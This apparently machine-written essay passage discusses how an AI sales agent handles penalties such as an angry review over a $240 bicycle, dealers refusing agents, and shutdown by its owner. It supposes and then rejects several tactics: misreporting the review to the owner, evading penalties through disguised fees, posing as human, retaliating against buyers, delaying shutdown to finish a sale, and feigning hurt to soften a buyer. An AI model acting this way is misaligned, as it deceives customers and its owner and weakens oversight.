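Suppose the agent did sell the bicycle for $240, and the buyer has since learned what other bicycles cost, left an angry review, and told friends not to buy from the seller. This hurts the owner, so the agent should tell the owner what happened, including its own part in it. If it summarised the review as "a dispute about price", it would be putting its own record ahead of the owner's interests.

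The review is also evidence of what people find unfair. An agent could use it to change how it prices the next bicycle, and a company that runs many agents could look for the same complaint across thousands of sales. People who refuse unfair offers in order to train an AI are counting on someone to do this. One objection is that an agent which gives way after every penalty will attract more of them. Some people punish generous sellers, and others complain because it takes little effort. But the agent can learn from a penalty without giving in to it, by checking the facts first. Here they support the buyer, who paid $90 more than the usual price. If another buyer left the same review after paying $150, the agent could politely point to the other listings and keep its price.

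An agent that evaded punishment would lose the information the punishment provides. It could list the next bicycle under a new name, move $90 of the price into a "preparation fee", or look for customers who never complain. These tactics would keep profits up but leave the unfairness in place. An agent might also hide that it is a machine, since people offer machines less.

That temptation will be strongest when businesses refuse to deal with agents at all. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asks whether they will be fair to a buyer who sends software to negotiate. A car dealer can control which prices it discloses, through which channels and on what conditions, so even a buyer with an excellent agent may be at a disadvantage. Kern's interviewee has an interest in the answer because he or she runs a company that sells such agents, but the worry is reasonable.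 A dealer who shuts out agents penalises their principals, most of whom have done nothing wrong. But an agent that poses as a human customer to get a price would deceive the dealer and confirm the suspicion that got agents excluded. It should tell its principal that the dealer won't deal with it, and let them phone the dealer or complain to a regulator.

Retaliation does more damage than evasion because it discourages people from punishing free riders, as it did in Nikiforakis's experiment. An agent that answered a bad review with a bad review of the buyer would teach customers not to complain, and agents can retaliate with less effort and more reliably than people. An agent that never retaliates can still protect its principal from exploitation by asking for payment in advance or by declining to deal again with anyone who takes advantage, and it can appeal openly against a penalty it thinks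 is wrong.

A penalty from someone with authority over the agent is different from a customer's bad review. The customer can't give the agent orders, but its owner and the company that runs it can switch it off. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which a model should stay correctable, make its errors visible and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. An agent may tell its owner that it thinks a shutdown is a mistake, but it shouldn't try to delay the shutdown to finish a sale.

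Finally, the agent has to decide how to answer the angry buyer. A reply that sounds hurt might satisfy the buyer, as it did people in Eng and Yam's research, and keep the buyer from looking for someone else to punish. Some people would consider such a reply a white lie, like telling a host that dinner was delicious.

But the reply also benefits the seller, because a buyer who feels sorry for the agent may soften the review. In that respect it is like the Project Deal agent's plea of poverty to get a lower price. The reply is also a statement about the agent itself, one of the subjects on which Anthropic thinks people most need to be able to trust an AI. If nobody knows whether the agent can feel anything, the agent can't know whether "that hurt me" or "I'm only a program and feel nothing" is true. It can leave out both and say that the buyer paid $90 above the usual price, that it has told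 the seller, and that it will show the next buyer the local listings before naming a price. If the seller agrees, it can offer to return the $90.
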